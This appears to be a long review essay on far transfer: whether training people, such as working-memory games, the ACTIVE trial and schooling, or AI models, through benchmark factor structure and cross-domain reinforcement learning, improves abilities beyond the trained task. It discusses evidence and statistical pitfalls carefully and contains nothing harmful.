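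Researchers also disagree about whether the type of control group affects the results. Jacky Au and colleagues also combined earlier meta-analyses and found no meaningful difference between passive and active controls. Gobet and Sala reply that this analysis counted some studies more than once and mixed near with far transfer, when only far transfer seems to depend on the control group. Their reply is plausible. The dispute does not affect the trial by Redick and colleagues, in which the trained group did no better than either control group.

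Gobet and Sala state that "Far-transfer effects do not exist." That goes beyond their evidence, which comes from programmes of a particular kind and from tests taken immediately after training. Only three of the chess samples had active controls. Still, there is very little evidence that a few weeks of mental exercise makes people generally more intelligent.

Even near transfer varies between groups. After corrections, working-memory training improved scores on other memory tests by about 0.35 standard deviations in typically developing children but only 0.17 in adults. For older people with mild cognitive impairment, *Cognitive transfer and durability of computerised cognitive training in older adults* pooled six trials and found a near-transfer effect of 0.14, with a margin of error wide enough to include no effect.

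### The ACTIVE trial after twenty years

The most surprising claim of a distant benefit comes from ACTIVE, a large American trial of mental training in older adults. In 1998 and 1999 it recruited 2,802 people aged 65 or over and randomly assigned them to training in memory, reasoning or speed, or to a control group that received no training or other contact. In the speed training, people had to find objects that appeared on a screen for shorter and shorter periods. Each course had up to ten sessions over five or six weeks, and some people received booster sessions about one and three years later.

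The courses mostly improved the abilities they trained. Immediately afterwards, 87 percent of the speed group, 74 percent of the reasoning group and 26 percent of the memory group had reliably improved in the ability they had trained. The speed and reasoning groups still had an advantage in those abilities ten years later.

Coe, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years*, used records from Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, to track dementia diagnoses among the 2,021 participants they could follow. Over 20 years, 49 percent of the control group was diagnosed, compared with 44 or 45 percent of each trained group. None of these gaps was statistically significant after adjusting for age, health and other differences.

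People who had speed training and were assigned to boosters received diagnoses at a rate about 25 percent lower than the control group's, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 41 percent. People who finished speed training but were not assigned to boosters had the same risk as the control group. Boosters made no significant difference in the memory or reasoning groups.

If the finding holds up, at most 18 sessions of spotting objects on a screen delayed dementia for years. But the trial offered boosters only to people who had completed at least eight of the first ten sessions, and these people may have been healthier or more diligent than the average member of the control group. A fairer comparison is with people who also completed the speed training but were randomly assigned to no boosters. The dementia rate was 19 percent lower in the booster group than in this group, and the margin of error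 just reached zero.

The researchers' preregistered plan did not mention boosters, an omission they describe as an oversight. One of them owns stock in the company that sells the speed training. The control group was also passive. This matters less for a medical diagnosis than for a test score, although people who feel they have taken part in something useful may change how they live. The result deserves another trial, but on its own it does little to revive the general case for far transfer.

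### Learning that does carry over

School raises intelligence scores. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined studies of more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education adds between one and five IQ points. Some studies compared people who had the same score as children but then spent different lengths of time in education. Others examined changes in the law that kept pupils in school longer, and a third group compared children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school. Each method has weaknesses, but all three showed a benefit, and it seemed to last into old age.

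A year of school takes far more time than any brain-training course, and Redick's volunteers trained for only 10 to 13 hours in total. Schools also teach many things that intelligence tests measure directly, such as vocabulary and arithmetic, so higher scores might come from many near transfers without any change in general ability. Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary examined this possibility in about a thousand Scots who took an intelligence test at 11 and more tests at around 70. The model that best fitted the data was one in which education improved particular skills directly and had no effect on what all the tests had in common.

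Teaching people a widely useful principle can also improve their reasoning on unrelated problems. Richard Nisbett and colleagues tested this with the statistical rule that small samples are unreliable. In one experiment, they telephoned students on an introductory statistics course, pretending to run a survey about sport. They asked, for instance, why baseball players often have extraordinary batting averages two weeks into the season but never at the end of it. Students called at the end of the course were more likely than those called at the start to explain that a few games are too small a sample.

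Another study, by Darrin Lehman, Richard Lempert and Nisbett, followed graduate students for two years. Psychology students' scores on everyday problems of statistics and method rose by about 70 percent and medical students' by about 25 percent, while law and chemistry students barely improved. Psychologists and doctors constantly have to reason about uncertain evidence from people, which chemists seldom do. As with Judd's lesson on how water bends light, the old and new problems looked different but shared a principle.

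Transfer of this kind can weaken with time. Geoffrey Fong and Nisbett taught students the rule about samples, using examples from either sport or ability testing. Immediately afterwards, the students applied it equally well in both areas. Two weeks later, they did better in the area where they had learned it, although they still outperformed untrained students in the other.

Transfer can also depend on a hint, as in Gick and Holyoak's tumour problem. About one in ten students solves the problem without help. In one of the 1980 experiments, 20 percent solved it after reading the story of the general, and 92 percent did when the experimenters also told them to use the story. Each group had fewer than 20 people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is too large to be chance. In later experiments, the share who solved it without a hint roughly doubled, to 45 percent, when students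 first read two stories with the same solution and described how they were alike. Comparing examples may help people notice the principle behind them.

Bransford and Schwartz objected that someone who fails a transfer test may still be better prepared to learn. In a 2004 experiment, Daniel Schwartz and Taylor Martin tested this idea with 15-year-olds who were learning to compare scores from different scales, such as a high jump and a long jump. Some pupils tried to invent their own method, and hardly any found a correct one. Others learned a method from the teacher and practised it. Half of each group then took a test that included a worked example of a better method. The pupils who had tried to invent a method and then saw the example solved a later problem about twice as often as the others. A test without the example would have shown no difference between the two ways of teaching.

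The objection also has some force against the training trials, which measured scores on fixed tests and rarely measured how quickly people learned something new. It would be useful to know, for example, whether n-back players learn a language faster. But an effect that nobody has measured is not evidence for the training, and the successful experiments taught pupils about the same subject they went on to learn.

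### Why do abilities correlate if training one rarely lifts the rest?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look quite different. The English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed this pattern, called the positive manifold, in 1904 when he compared schoolchildren's marks in subjects such as classics, French and mathematics. He proposed that each score has two parts. One comes from a general factor, which he called *g*, and the other is specific to the test:

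score on test *i* = *aᵢ* × *g* + *sᵢ*

Here *aᵢ* is the test's loading, which measures how closely scores on the test follow the general factor. If the specific parts are uncorrelated with one another and all the quantities are standardized, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings.

In Redick and colleagues' data, two versions of the abstract pattern test had loadings on *g* of 0.71 and 0.67, so Spearman's theory predicts a correlation of 0.48 between them. Two speed tests, which involved comparing strings of letters or numbers, had loadings of only 0.21 and 0.16, for a predicted correlation of 0.03. Yet the other tests together could predict about 69 percent of the variation in the number test. The number test must therefore share a great deal besides *g* with at least one of them, presumably the letter test, which is almost the same task. To account for this kind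 of overlap, later psychologists added narrower factors, such as speed and memory, beneath the general one.

A general factor (*g*) summarises correlations between scores on different tasks, and psychologists disagree about what produces it. Spearman thought it reflected a common cause, a kind of mental energy that every task draws on. Modern candidates include the efficiency of the brain's signalling and the ability to control attention. On the common-cause view, practising a task improves the part of the score specific to that task and leaves *g* unchanged.

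Spearman's critic Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can appear without any common cause. Suppose the mind has 100 independent processes, and each test draws equally on a random 50 of them. Two tests will share 25 processes on average, which gives a correlation of 25/50, or 0.5. Almost every pair of tests will correlate positively, and the statistics will produce a general factor, even though no single process is used in all the tests. More recently, Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway have argued that many tests overlap because they require some of the same processes for controlling attention.

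Correlations alone can't easily settle which explanation is right. Thomson's theory implies that strengthening a shared process should improve performance on every test that uses it, but a training experiment can check this only if the training strengthens such a process. Practice can greatly improve performance on one task without strengthening any process it shares with others. For example, the n-back player who got furthest in Redick's trial reached *n* = 10 and reported grouping items into threes and picturing each letter inside its square. Those tricks would not help with finding a missing pattern in a grid. This is only an illustration, since the other players' strategies had no clear relation to how well they did, but it resembles how chess masters learn familiar groups of pieces.

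The high correlation between working memory and intelligence was a poor guide to what training would do, because it describes how people differ from one another, while training changes what one person can do. If a course raised everyone's n-back score by the same amount, the correlation between n-back and intelligence scores would stay the same, even if nobody had become better at reasoning. The same limit applies to general factors in the scores of AI systems. A weak correlation can mislead too. In a country where nearly every adult reads fluently, reading ability may correlate only weakly with engineering ability, but hardly anyone there could have become an engineer without learning to read.

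## Do AI systems that score well in one domain score well in others?

A language model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on others, even when the benchmarks look quite different. People's test scores show a similar pattern, called a positive manifold. A safety reviewer who has only a model's programming score can therefore infer something about how well it plans laboratory work. How much she can infer depends on which models she is comparing and why their scores are correlated.

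### From a table of scores to a few dimensions

Studies of this question start from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Researchers usually standardise the columns, so that a score of 1 means one standard deviation better than the average model. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model:

component score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*z*ₖ

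Here *zᵢ* is the model's standardised score on benchmark *i*, and *wᵢ* is that benchmark's weight. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always give more variation. Each component after the first is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with all earlier components. Factor models such as Spearman's are similar, but they also treat part of each score as specific to its test.

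Suppose that scores on a coding test and a science test correlate at 0.8 across a set of models, and that a vision test correlates at 0.5 with each of them. The analysis gives these components:

| Component | Coding weight | Science weight | Vision weight | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 73.7% |
| Second | 0.36 | 0.36 | −0.86 | 19.6% |
| Third | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 6.7% |

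All the weights in the first component are positive, so a model scores high on it by doing well at everything. The second component separates models that are better at coding and science than at vision from models with the opposite profile. The third measures the small remaining differences between coding and science.

The share of variation explained by the first component depends partly on the number of tests. If *k* tests all correlate at *r*, the share is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*. Two completely unrelated tests give a share of 50 percent, so that figure is no evidence that two tests are related. With 40 tests, the same figure would be strong evidence that they are related, because unrelated tests would give a share of only 2.5 percent.

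### One factor or several?

The first studies disagreed about how many underlying factors explain language models' scores. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models and found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The same year David Ilić found only one. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) describes a later study by Ilić and Gilles Gignac, which covered 591 models and 12 benchmarks and attributed about 66 percent of the variation to a general factor. Ilić and Gignac preferred the term "achievement" to "intelligence" because the scores seemed to reflect acquired knowledge more than an ability to solve new problems.

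Newer and larger tables also show a dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found one across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *AGC-Bench* (2026) found a similar pattern in creative work. It combined 67 sets of creative tasks into six domains and tested 83 models, and one factor accounted for 81.5 percent of the variation. This creativity factor correlated with general knowledge and reasoning but was distinguishable from both.

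The highest correlations come from school and university subjects. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores of 4,272 models on 56 subjects in MMLU, a large multiple-choice test that ranges from law to abstract algebra. The correlations between subjects ran from 0.489 to 0.991, with a median of 0.916. But every subject used the same four-option format, and about 98 percent of the models were variants that hobbyists and companies had made from a small number of base models. The study therefore provides much less evidence than its sample size suggests.

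### Epoch AI's index

The research group Epoch AI collects scores on a wider range of tasks. In a comparison of 17 benchmarks, the median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. A rank correlation measures how closely two tests agree on the order of the models, regardless of the gaps between their scores. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and only modestly lower, at 0.68, for benchmarks in different categories.

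Because the scores agree so well, Epoch AI condenses them into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. With *α* at 1, a model two units above it should score 88 percent. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Since the method estimates difficulty and capability together, it can compare models that never took the same test, provided that other models link the tests.

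Ho and colleagues combined scores from many benchmarks into one estimate of each model's capability, then compared it with a measure that had not gone into it, the model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. The capability estimate accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62 percent for single benchmarks. A reviewer would therefore do better with an average over many tests than with a programming score alone.

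Epoch AI's published index puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can get a low index even if it is very capable in its own domain. It also publishes separate versions for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general index of 155 can have a mathematics index of 160, which means it does as well at mathematics as expected of a model with a general index of 160.

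Greg Burnham found differences of this kind beyond the first component in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. The first component accounted for about half the variation and gave positive weights of similar size to tests of science, programming, mathematics and games. The second was barely stronger than random numbers would produce. It gave positive weights to tests in which a model operates a computer, does office work or runs a simulated factory, and negative weights to two vision tests and the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark. Burnham showed the weights to a colleague, who recognised the profile of Anthropic's Claude models. The five models that scored highest on the second component were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

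Ho and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their formula's errors. Claude models did better than predicted on a test of repairing software and worse than predicted on one that required interpreting images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Both analyses use Epoch AI's data, so they don't confirm each other independently. But the pattern fits what Anthropic was known to be working on, and five models from one company would be unlikely to come out on top by chance.

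### Newer and larger models are better at everything

Benchmark tables usually mix models of very different ages and sizes, and this alone can produce high correlations. Suppose developers release many models in each of five years, and average scores on two tests both rise by one unit a year. Within any single year, scores on each test have a standard deviation of one unit, and scores on the two tests are uncorrelated. The yearly averages have a variance of 2 and the differences within a year have a variance of 1, so the correlation over all five years is 2/(2 + 1), or 0.67. That is almost exactly Epoch AI's figure for benchmarks in different categories, although the two abilities in this example are correlated only because both improve over time.

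Epoch AI acknowledges this problem. Its time-horizon data cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. Another of its benchmarks, on understanding long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so other tests are more likely to rank them differently.

The opposite effect, which statisticians call range restriction, arises when someone compares only similar models. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.68 and each has a variance of 1. The part of the second score that one can predict from the first has a variance of 0.68², or 0.462, and the remaining scatter has a variance of 0.538. Now keep only models that are closer together, so that the spread of scores on the first test halves. The predictable part shrinks to a quarter of its former variance, 0.116, but the scatter stays the same. The new correlation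 is the square root of 0.116/(0.116 + 0.538), or about 0.42. In general, if the spread shrinks to a fraction *u* of its former size, the correlation becomes

*r*′ = *ur* / √(1 − *r*² + *u*²*r*²)

With the drop in correlation from 0.68 to 0.42, the first test accounts for 18 percent of the variation in the second, down from 46 percent. The formula assumes a straight-line relationship with even scatter, but Epoch AI's 0.68 is a rank correlation, so 0.42 is only a rough estimate for its data.

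A large rise in the programming score is therefore strong evidence that this year's model will plan laboratory work better than a model from three years ago. But if the reviewer is choosing among rival models released within the same few months, the one with the highest programming score may well not be the best at planning laboratory work.

Researchers can also adjust for the age or size of models before correlating their scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) adjusted for size, using the scores of 4,395 models on 19 sets of reasoning puzzles. The average rank correlation between puzzle sets was 0.64 before the adjustment. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns predicted each score from the model's number of weights and correlated only the part of each score that size did not predict.

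Model size accounted for only about 47 percent of the variation in the dominant factor, so Kearns goes too far in concluding that the general factor is best understood as a proxy for size. Kearns also withheld one puzzle set at a time and predicted the top fifth of scores on it. Predictions from size alone had an average squared error of 3.56, compared with 1.47 for predictions from components of the other puzzle scores and 1.16 for Kearns's model, which combined size with several abilities. Scores on other puzzles evidently contain a lot of information that size does not.

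In Kearns's preferred analysis, the dominant factor split into smaller ones, and the three largest accounted for 41, 36 and 14 percent of the shared variation. But nearly the same three factors appeared when Kearns left size out and only transformed the scores to allow for guessing and the 100 percent ceiling. Transforming the scores seems to matter more here than including size.

Krakauer instead removed a straight-line trend over release date from each benchmark's scores. Across 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, this lowered the first component's share of the variation from 90 to 77 percent, and all ten correlations between benchmarks remained positive. The result agrees with Kearns in direction, but 19 models is a very small sample, and a straight line won't capture sudden jumps in progress.

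Krakauer also argues that models are becoming more specialised. Among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, the first component accounted for 92 percent of the variation on four benchmarks. Among four models released from September 2024, after developers began training models to reason at length before answering, it accounted for 64 percent. The paper acknowledges that four models can't establish a trend. It also reports that most benchmarks correlate negatively with each other once the first component is removed, with an average correlation of −0.24. However, when five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, removing it makes what remains of each model's five scores add up to about zero. That alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25, whether or not the models are specialised.

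Subtracting the effect of size or date can remove too little or too much. The number of weights is a crude measure of the scale of training, because one model may train on far more text than another of the same size, so some of Kearns's remaining 0.48 may still reflect scale. But larger models may be better at everything because more training builds a general ability, and subtracting the effect of size would then remove part of the general ability the analysis is trying to detect.

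### What every model can or cannot do

A factor analysis detects only abilities on which the models differ. The ADeLe Team, who have proposed an alternative, point out that an ability explains none of the variation among the models in a sample if they all have it or all lack it. This causes little trouble in human testing, because the structure of people's abilities changes slowly. But the population of AI models changes every few months, so a factor analysis can detect an ability when a few models acquire it and miss it once they all have it. The team thinks this is one reason Burnell and Ilić disagreed, along with their limited choice of benchmarks.

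A dominant general factor is therefore compatible with very uneven capability. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people. In one, the test-taker opens boxes to find hidden tokens and must avoid boxes that can no longer contain one. The researchers showed the models the full history of their moves so they had nothing to remember, yet several scored close to zero on the harder version when the boxes appeared only as images. In one comparison, adding a text description of the same boxes raised GPT-5's score from 0.631 to 0.989 out of 1. People scored 0.90 on average even without the history, with no significant difference between text and images.

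On abstract pattern puzzles, the contrast was reversed. People solved about 81 percent of the image puzzles but only about 44 percent of a version made of letters and symbols, whereas the models did better with text. The human samples for the new tests had only 9 or 11 people, but the differences are large.

A single scale of difficulty cannot fit both people and AI models. Most people solve nearly all of the simple visual puzzles that AI researchers use as benchmarks but do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. In the summer of 2026, analysts compared human groups and models on four scales, covering abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. The best models ranked above every human group on scientific knowledge but below human experts on abstract puzzles. However, the analysts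 had only 6 percent of the possible scores, and they got stable results only after adding assumptions, such as that an expert is at least as good as an average person at everything. Four scales were convenient to use, but the data do not show that four is the right number.

### Predicting from what a task demands

An alternative is to decide in advance which abilities matter and then rate every question by how much of each it requires. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), by Lexin Zhou and colleagues, introduced this method as ADeLe, short for "AI evaluation with Demand Levels", and was later published in *Nature*. The first version of ADeLe has 18 scales, including several kinds of reasoning, attention, comprehension and knowledge of different sciences.

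A language model uses a written rubric to rate each question on every scale. The researchers then run the model they want to assess on many rated questions and build a profile of its abilities by recording how its success rate falls as the demand on each scale rises. A statistical program learns from the same results which combinations of demands the assessed model can meet, and can then estimate that model's chance of success on a question from a task the model has never attempted.

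The researchers tested such predictions on 15 models. They measured accuracy as the probability that the method would rate a question the model answered correctly as easier for that model than one it answered wrongly. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The 15 results average about 0.82 on new questions from familiar tasks and about 0.80 on questions from tasks the method had not seen. For GPT-4o, accuracy fell from 0.882 to 0.851. The predictions were only slightly worse on unseen tasks, which is encouraging for people who have to evaluate a model before deploying it.

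The achievement is smaller than it may look because, when questions range from trivial to very hard, a good estimate of difficulty is enough to rank many of them correctly. The researchers also trained a language model to predict successes directly, and it ranked questions almost as well, although its probabilities were less accurate. The unseen tasks came from the same collection of about 20 benchmarks, and all 15 models predate March 2025, when the researchers first published the method.

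For the enzyme project, the reviewer could use the method to rate the biological knowledge and reasoning that each step requires, then compare those ratings with the model's profile. She might learn that a high programming score came mostly from questions that required no biology. But the first version of the method has no scales for planning and carrying out a long piece of work, the ability she most wants to predict.

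Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) present a method with a narrower aim in *Item Response Scaling Laws*. It can estimate a model's ability from only 50 questions per benchmark and use the estimate to forecast the model's score on another benchmark. They claim this only for benchmarks that measure the same thing, which is close to what psychologists call near transfer.

### Predicting from how a model works

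A test also produces transcripts, step-by-step records of how a model reached its answers. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, the October 2026 study, found that agentic transcripts were good predictors of ability in mathematics and science. It used only transcripts of correct answers to questions that the best earlier models had all solved. Scores on these questions could not distinguish the models. A language model judged which of two correct solutions came from the more capable model. The researchers used earlier models of known ability to convert many of these judgments into an estimate of each new model's ability, then compared the estimate with that model's results on harder questions.

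The table gives the average squared error of the estimates for the two agentic domains. The last column shows the error from ignoring the transcripts and assuming a new model is as good as the average earlier model.

| Ability predicted | Transcripts from the same domain | Transcripts from the other agentic domain | Mathematics transcripts | Science transcripts | No transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
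| Coding | 0.14 | 0.35 | 2.52 | 1.59 | 2.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.26 | 0.33 | 1.16 | 0.94 | 1.39 |

Coding transcripts predicted cybersecurity ability almost as well as cybersecurity transcripts did. Mathematics and science transcripts did not significantly improve predictions in either domain compared with using no transcripts.

The result does not show that agentic skill includes mathematical skill but not the reverse, because a correlation between two abilities is the same in both directions. The asymmetry more probably comes from the transcripts. A record of an agent trying commands, reading error messages and changing its plan may reveal more about a model than a correct solution to an easy mathematics problem. Consistent with this, the judges were less reliable in mathematics and science even when predicting ability within the same subject, and failed to beat the simple average in four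 of ten periods. The study had no agentic mathematics tasks, so it cannot separate the effect of the subject from the effect of working in steps with tools.

The reviewer should look at the score and also read how the model repaired the software, especially where its first attempt failed.

The method can still fail badly when developers change how they train models. The first widely available reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, arrived in early 2025. Judges that had learned from earlier models underestimated the mathematical ability of all five reasoning models in the test. The average squared error was 6.20 for these models, compared with 0.24 for three conventional models released in the same months. Hiding the long reasoning from the judges only cut the error by about half.

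### Deep or contingent?

Burnham describes two possible reasons why one dimension captures so much of the variation in benchmark scores. In what he calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise this ability, and raising it makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving each one takes separate work. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers do all of that work at once.

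AI systems have differed in how far their abilities extend beyond one task. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played better than any person but could do nothing else. The early large language models learned to predict ordinary internet text and overtook specialised programs at one language task after another.

The two worlds differ most in domains that no developer has trained models on. One example would be a test of diagnosing faults in an obscure kind of antique loom from a written description, if no developer had collected material on the subject. In the deep world, scores on this test should rise with each generation of models, roughly in step with the general index. In the contingent world, scores should stay about the same until a developer trains models on looms, however much the models improve at programming and mathematics.

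For the tested domains, though, both worlds produce the same table. The deep world follows Spearman's formula, with a general ability in the place of *g*. Now suppose that in the contingent world every developer divides its training budget among the domains in roughly the same proportions. Then

score on test *i* = *aᵢ* × training budget + specific part

This has the same form as Spearman's formula. A principal component analysis would produce a large first component in either case and would not show whether it reflected an ability or the developer's budget. Thomson's theory of overlapping processes posed the same difficulty for the human general factor. More benchmarks would not help if they all covered subjects that developers already work on, and most benchmarks cover subjects that developers and their customers care about.

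Burnham thinks the Claude component is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. He finds stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on specialised training material for particular industries, which would be strange if general improvement made that material unnecessary. But a company might buy such material because it brings faster gains in a profitable field, even if those gains also carry over to other fields. The spending therefore casts doubt on little more than the purest form of the deep world.

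A real version of the loom test would be more informative, and Burnham proposes something like it. He would find an unusual benchmark that cannot have leaked into the training data and check whether scores on it correlate with general capability. He sees two obstacles. Outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they cannot be sure which benchmarks are unusual. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, so the unusual ones that people hear about are a biased sample.

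The two worlds are also extremes, and transfer could be partial. Training on code might teach a model to check its work, which helps in a laboratory, without teaching it anything about enzymes. The reviewer's programming score would then be a fair guide to the model's performance on one part of the project but useless for another. Only a training experiment can show how much of what a model learns from code carries over.

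## Does training an AI in one domain improve it in others?

Memory games and chess lessons do little to improve people's general abilities, but this is weak evidence about AI systems because they learn under very different conditions. A language model is trained on far more subjects than any person has time to study, and it stores what it learns about all of them in the same set of weights. Training on one subject can therefore change how the model handles any other, for better or worse.

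In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) trained models of two sizes on nine mixtures of web text, code and reference material, then tested them on 20 benchmarks in four categories, such as science and common sense. In the smaller models, with 240 million weights, a mixture that raised the score on one benchmark often lowered scores on others in the same category. In the larger models, with a billion weights, benchmarks in the same category tended to improve together. The smaller models may have lacked the capacity to learn everything, but the larger ones also trained on more than four times as much text, so size may not be the only cause. Both sizes are tiny by current standards.

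### Coverage instead of transfer

A developer can also try to train a model on every domain that users will ask about. A model that had learned tax law, virology and plumbing separately would look like a generalist even if learning one had not helped it with the others. It would need far transfer only for requests the developer had not planned for.

If a model does well in many domains only because its training data cover them, it should fail where data are missing. Data can be missing because few people write about a subject, companies keep their records private, or nobody has done the task before.

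A mathematics problem has the same answer in any language, so comparing a model's scores across languages can show how much worse it does in those it has seen less of. Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, wrote 100 templates for school word problems in 15 languages and generated 20 versions of each by changing the details. They tested open models, whose weights anyone can download. They estimated how much of each language the models had seen from the number of web pages in that language. For a model of average size, one standard deviation more web text (on a logarithmic scale) roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer. A model with 32 billion weights did about as well in Marathi as one with 10 billion did in English.

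The models had presumably learned most of their mathematics from English and other common languages, so a good deal of it transferred to Marathi, although the shortage of text made them perform worse. The shortage mattered less for larger models. In a model one standard deviation larger than average, the same increase in text multiplied the odds by about 1.6 instead of 2.2. However, size did little to close the gap for languages whose grammar differs greatly from English.

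### Four kinds of problem

In training experiments, results also depend on what a model has already seen. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model from Alibaba with 4 billion weights. They used reinforcement learning to train each copy on 5,000 problems of one of four kinds, then tested it on all four. The logic problems were about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. The table shows how many percentage points each copy gained.

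| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training in any domain improved mathematics, but only logic training improved logic much. Yang and colleagues suspect that the pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and few logic puzzles. Reinforcement learning on any subject could then bring out mathematical ability that the model already had, while the model had little ability in logic to draw on. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found a similar pattern. Mathematics, programming and science improved with training in other domains, while logic, simulation and questions about tables mostly needed training in the same domain. Even in mathematics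 and programming, scores rose much less on the harder tests than on the easier ones.

Some of these gains may not be improvements in reasoning. Before training, the model scored between 8 and 11 percent on the multiple-choice science test, where guessing would earn 25 percent. It must often have failed to give an answer in the required form, and learning to do so would raise its score without improving its grasp of science. The same doubt applies to the mathematics gains. Yang and colleagues recorded about 40 percent for the untrained model, but another team got 71.6 percent from the same model on the same 500 problems.

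Training in a second domain can also undo what a model learned in the first. A copy trained only on science scored 38.3 percent on the science test, but its score fell to 25.4 percent after further training on mathematics. A copy trained on mathematics first and then science scored 40.8 percent on the same test. Mixing mathematics, science and logic problems in a single run avoided most of this loss and gave better results in science and logic than training on either alone.

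### Imitation and reinforcement

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not improved in other domains.

These models differed in many ways, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base, a larger model related to the one above. They trained copies on the same mathematics problems by two methods. In imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, the copy learned to reproduce correct solutions written by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, the copy wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right. The table shows scores in percent.

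| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Detecting made-up claims | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Both methods taught mathematics well, but imitation made the model much worse in other domains. Imitation makes every word of the stronger model's solutions more probable, including habits of style unrelated to mathematics. Reinforcement learning works on text the model itself produced, so it changes the model less. Huan and colleagues confirmed this by comparing the probabilities that each copy gave to possible next words before and after training. The words that reinforcement learning shifted most were logical connectives such as "But" and "So", while imitation shifted many words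 irrelevant to the task.

The worst scores probably exaggerate the loss. The last test asks yes-or-no questions, so guessing would get about half right. A score of 2.3 percent suggests that the copy had stopped answering in the required form rather than forgotten the facts.

The benefits of reinforcement learning are less dependable than the table suggests. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B on the same mathematics problems. Qwen improved on eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics, and Gemma improved on four. On eight of the 14, one model improved while the other got worse. In tool use, for example, Qwen's score fell from 30.9 to 22.7 percent while Gemma's rose from 43.3 to 52.6. In planning, Qwen's score rose from 54.3 to 66.1 percent while Gemma's fell from 69.3 to 65.0.

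The comparison isn't quite fair, because Gemma had already been trained to follow instructions and gained only two points on the main mathematics test, so it had little new skill to transfer. But the results for Qwen also disagree with the earlier study. Huan and colleagues found that Qwen's instruction-following score rose slightly, from 69.2 to 70.0 percent, while Cheng and colleagues found that it fell from 66.2 to 59.6.

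Other experiments have had mixed results. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that mathematics training improves puzzle-solving but often makes models worse at programming. In *Warm Up Before You Train* (2025), reinforcement learning on a small set of programming problems lowered a model's mathematics score by 13.8 percent.

### Learning to disprove

The details of the reward can matter as much as the choice between imitation and reinforcement learning. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to find counterexamples, cases that disprove a general claim, as the number 2 disproves the claim that every prime number is odd. They removed one condition from each of a set of university-level theorems and kept 4,707 false statements for which a program could check a proposed counterexample.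 They set aside 201 of these for testing. The model first imitated 1,000 solutions, then practised on the remaining statements with reinforcement learning.

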